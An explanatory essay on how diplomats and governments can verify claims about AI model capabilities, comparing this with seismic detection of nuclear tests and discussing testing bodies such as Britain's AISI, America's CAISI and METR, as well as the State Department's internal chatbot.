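An underground explosion produces seismic waves that can be recorded in other countries, even if the government that set it off wants to keep it secret. NORSAR, in Norway, could therefore examine the American charge against China using the recording from Makanchi in Kazakhstan. Outside seismologists could challenge official estimates of Soviet tests in the 1980s for the same reason.

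An AI model on a company's computers sends out no such signal. Satellite pictures can show that a company is building a large data centre, and customs or sales records may show how many chips it bought, but neither shows what a model can do. Outsiders learn that only when the company releases the model, invites someone in or fails to keep its secrets. The 2026 dispute over China had one poor signal from one good station, whereas a comparable dispute about an unreleased model might have no outside evidence.

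One advantage of AI evidence is that an evaluator with access to a model can repeat a test, change one condition and see what happens, which nobody can do with the tremor of 22 June 2020. The evaluator could add defenders to Zero Energy, for example, or remove the head start. Any government with enough computers and skilled people can do this with downloadable models, so disputes about those models should be easier to settle than the one about Lop Nur.

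To make other AI claims checkable, negotiators would have to agree on access, as Moscow and Washington did for their nuclear test sites in 1988. A useful first agreement could give testers from several governments the same version of a model and let each government publish its own results. The companies would still know more than the testers, but no single government would control what the others learned.

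### The British arrangement

Britain's AI testers work at AISI, which, according to its technical report, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not the foreign ministry. Britain has thus chosen to have its diplomats borrow expertise from another department. The American arrangement looks much the same on paper, with CAISI in the Commerce Department.

In the British version, the institute published its result with the conditions attached. NCSC, which had reviewed the network's design, published a response. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells organizations that the result changes the risks they face. A British diplomat preparing for a meeting could read the test's findings in one place and the government's advice on how to respond in another. This separation is useful because a tester who also has to promote a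 policy may be tempted to overstate the result.

American diplomats can use the same documents, and an allied government's test of an American model has some credibility in third countries that an American test would lack. However, the institute had tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy and said it expected to test other companies' models later. A diplomat could not use the report to tell a foreign official whether Google's or Anthropic's best model could do the same.

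This doesn't show that British diplomats judge AI claims better than American ones. A good institute in another ministry helps only if someone in the foreign ministry reads its work carefully and calls when a draft speech contains an exaggerated claim. The British government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so its testers may also have a conflict of interest, though the Zero Energy result was unlikely to reassure the public.

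Nonprofit evaluators work with several of these governments. METR belongs to the consortium that CAISI's predecessor set up, works with AISI, and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on the largest models. An American diplomat negotiating in Brussels may therefore meet officials who have already talked to METR, and could easily call METR beforehand.

### Asking the chatbot

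Many American diplomats will probably ask a chatbot first. According to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, the TMF, a federal technology fund, spent $18.2 million helping the department adopt AI tools, and the department's chatbot has reached 62,000 employees. The fund does not name the supplier, but the department doesn't train its own large models, so the chatbot's model almost certainly comes from an AI company.

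A chatbot is quite good for learning the subject, and it is safer to use for finding questions to ask than for judging a claim. It can explain what a cyber range is, or suggest that an official ask about active defenders. It has no access to Anthropic's redacted evidence, and it may lack information about a report published last week unless someone gives it the text. If the claim concerns the company that made the underlying model, or a competitor, the official is again taking advice from an interested party, but with no obvious person to question about it.

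The fund's figures are good practice for that kind of reader. It reports that users save an average of two hours a week. If all 62,000 employees did so all year, they would save about 6.4 million hours, but the fund projects nearly 2 million for 2026. The gap may have a simple explanation. For example, many employees may rarely use the tool, or the average may come from a survey of keen users. Reading the AISI and METR reports requires the same habit of checking the arithmetic and asking which explanation is right.
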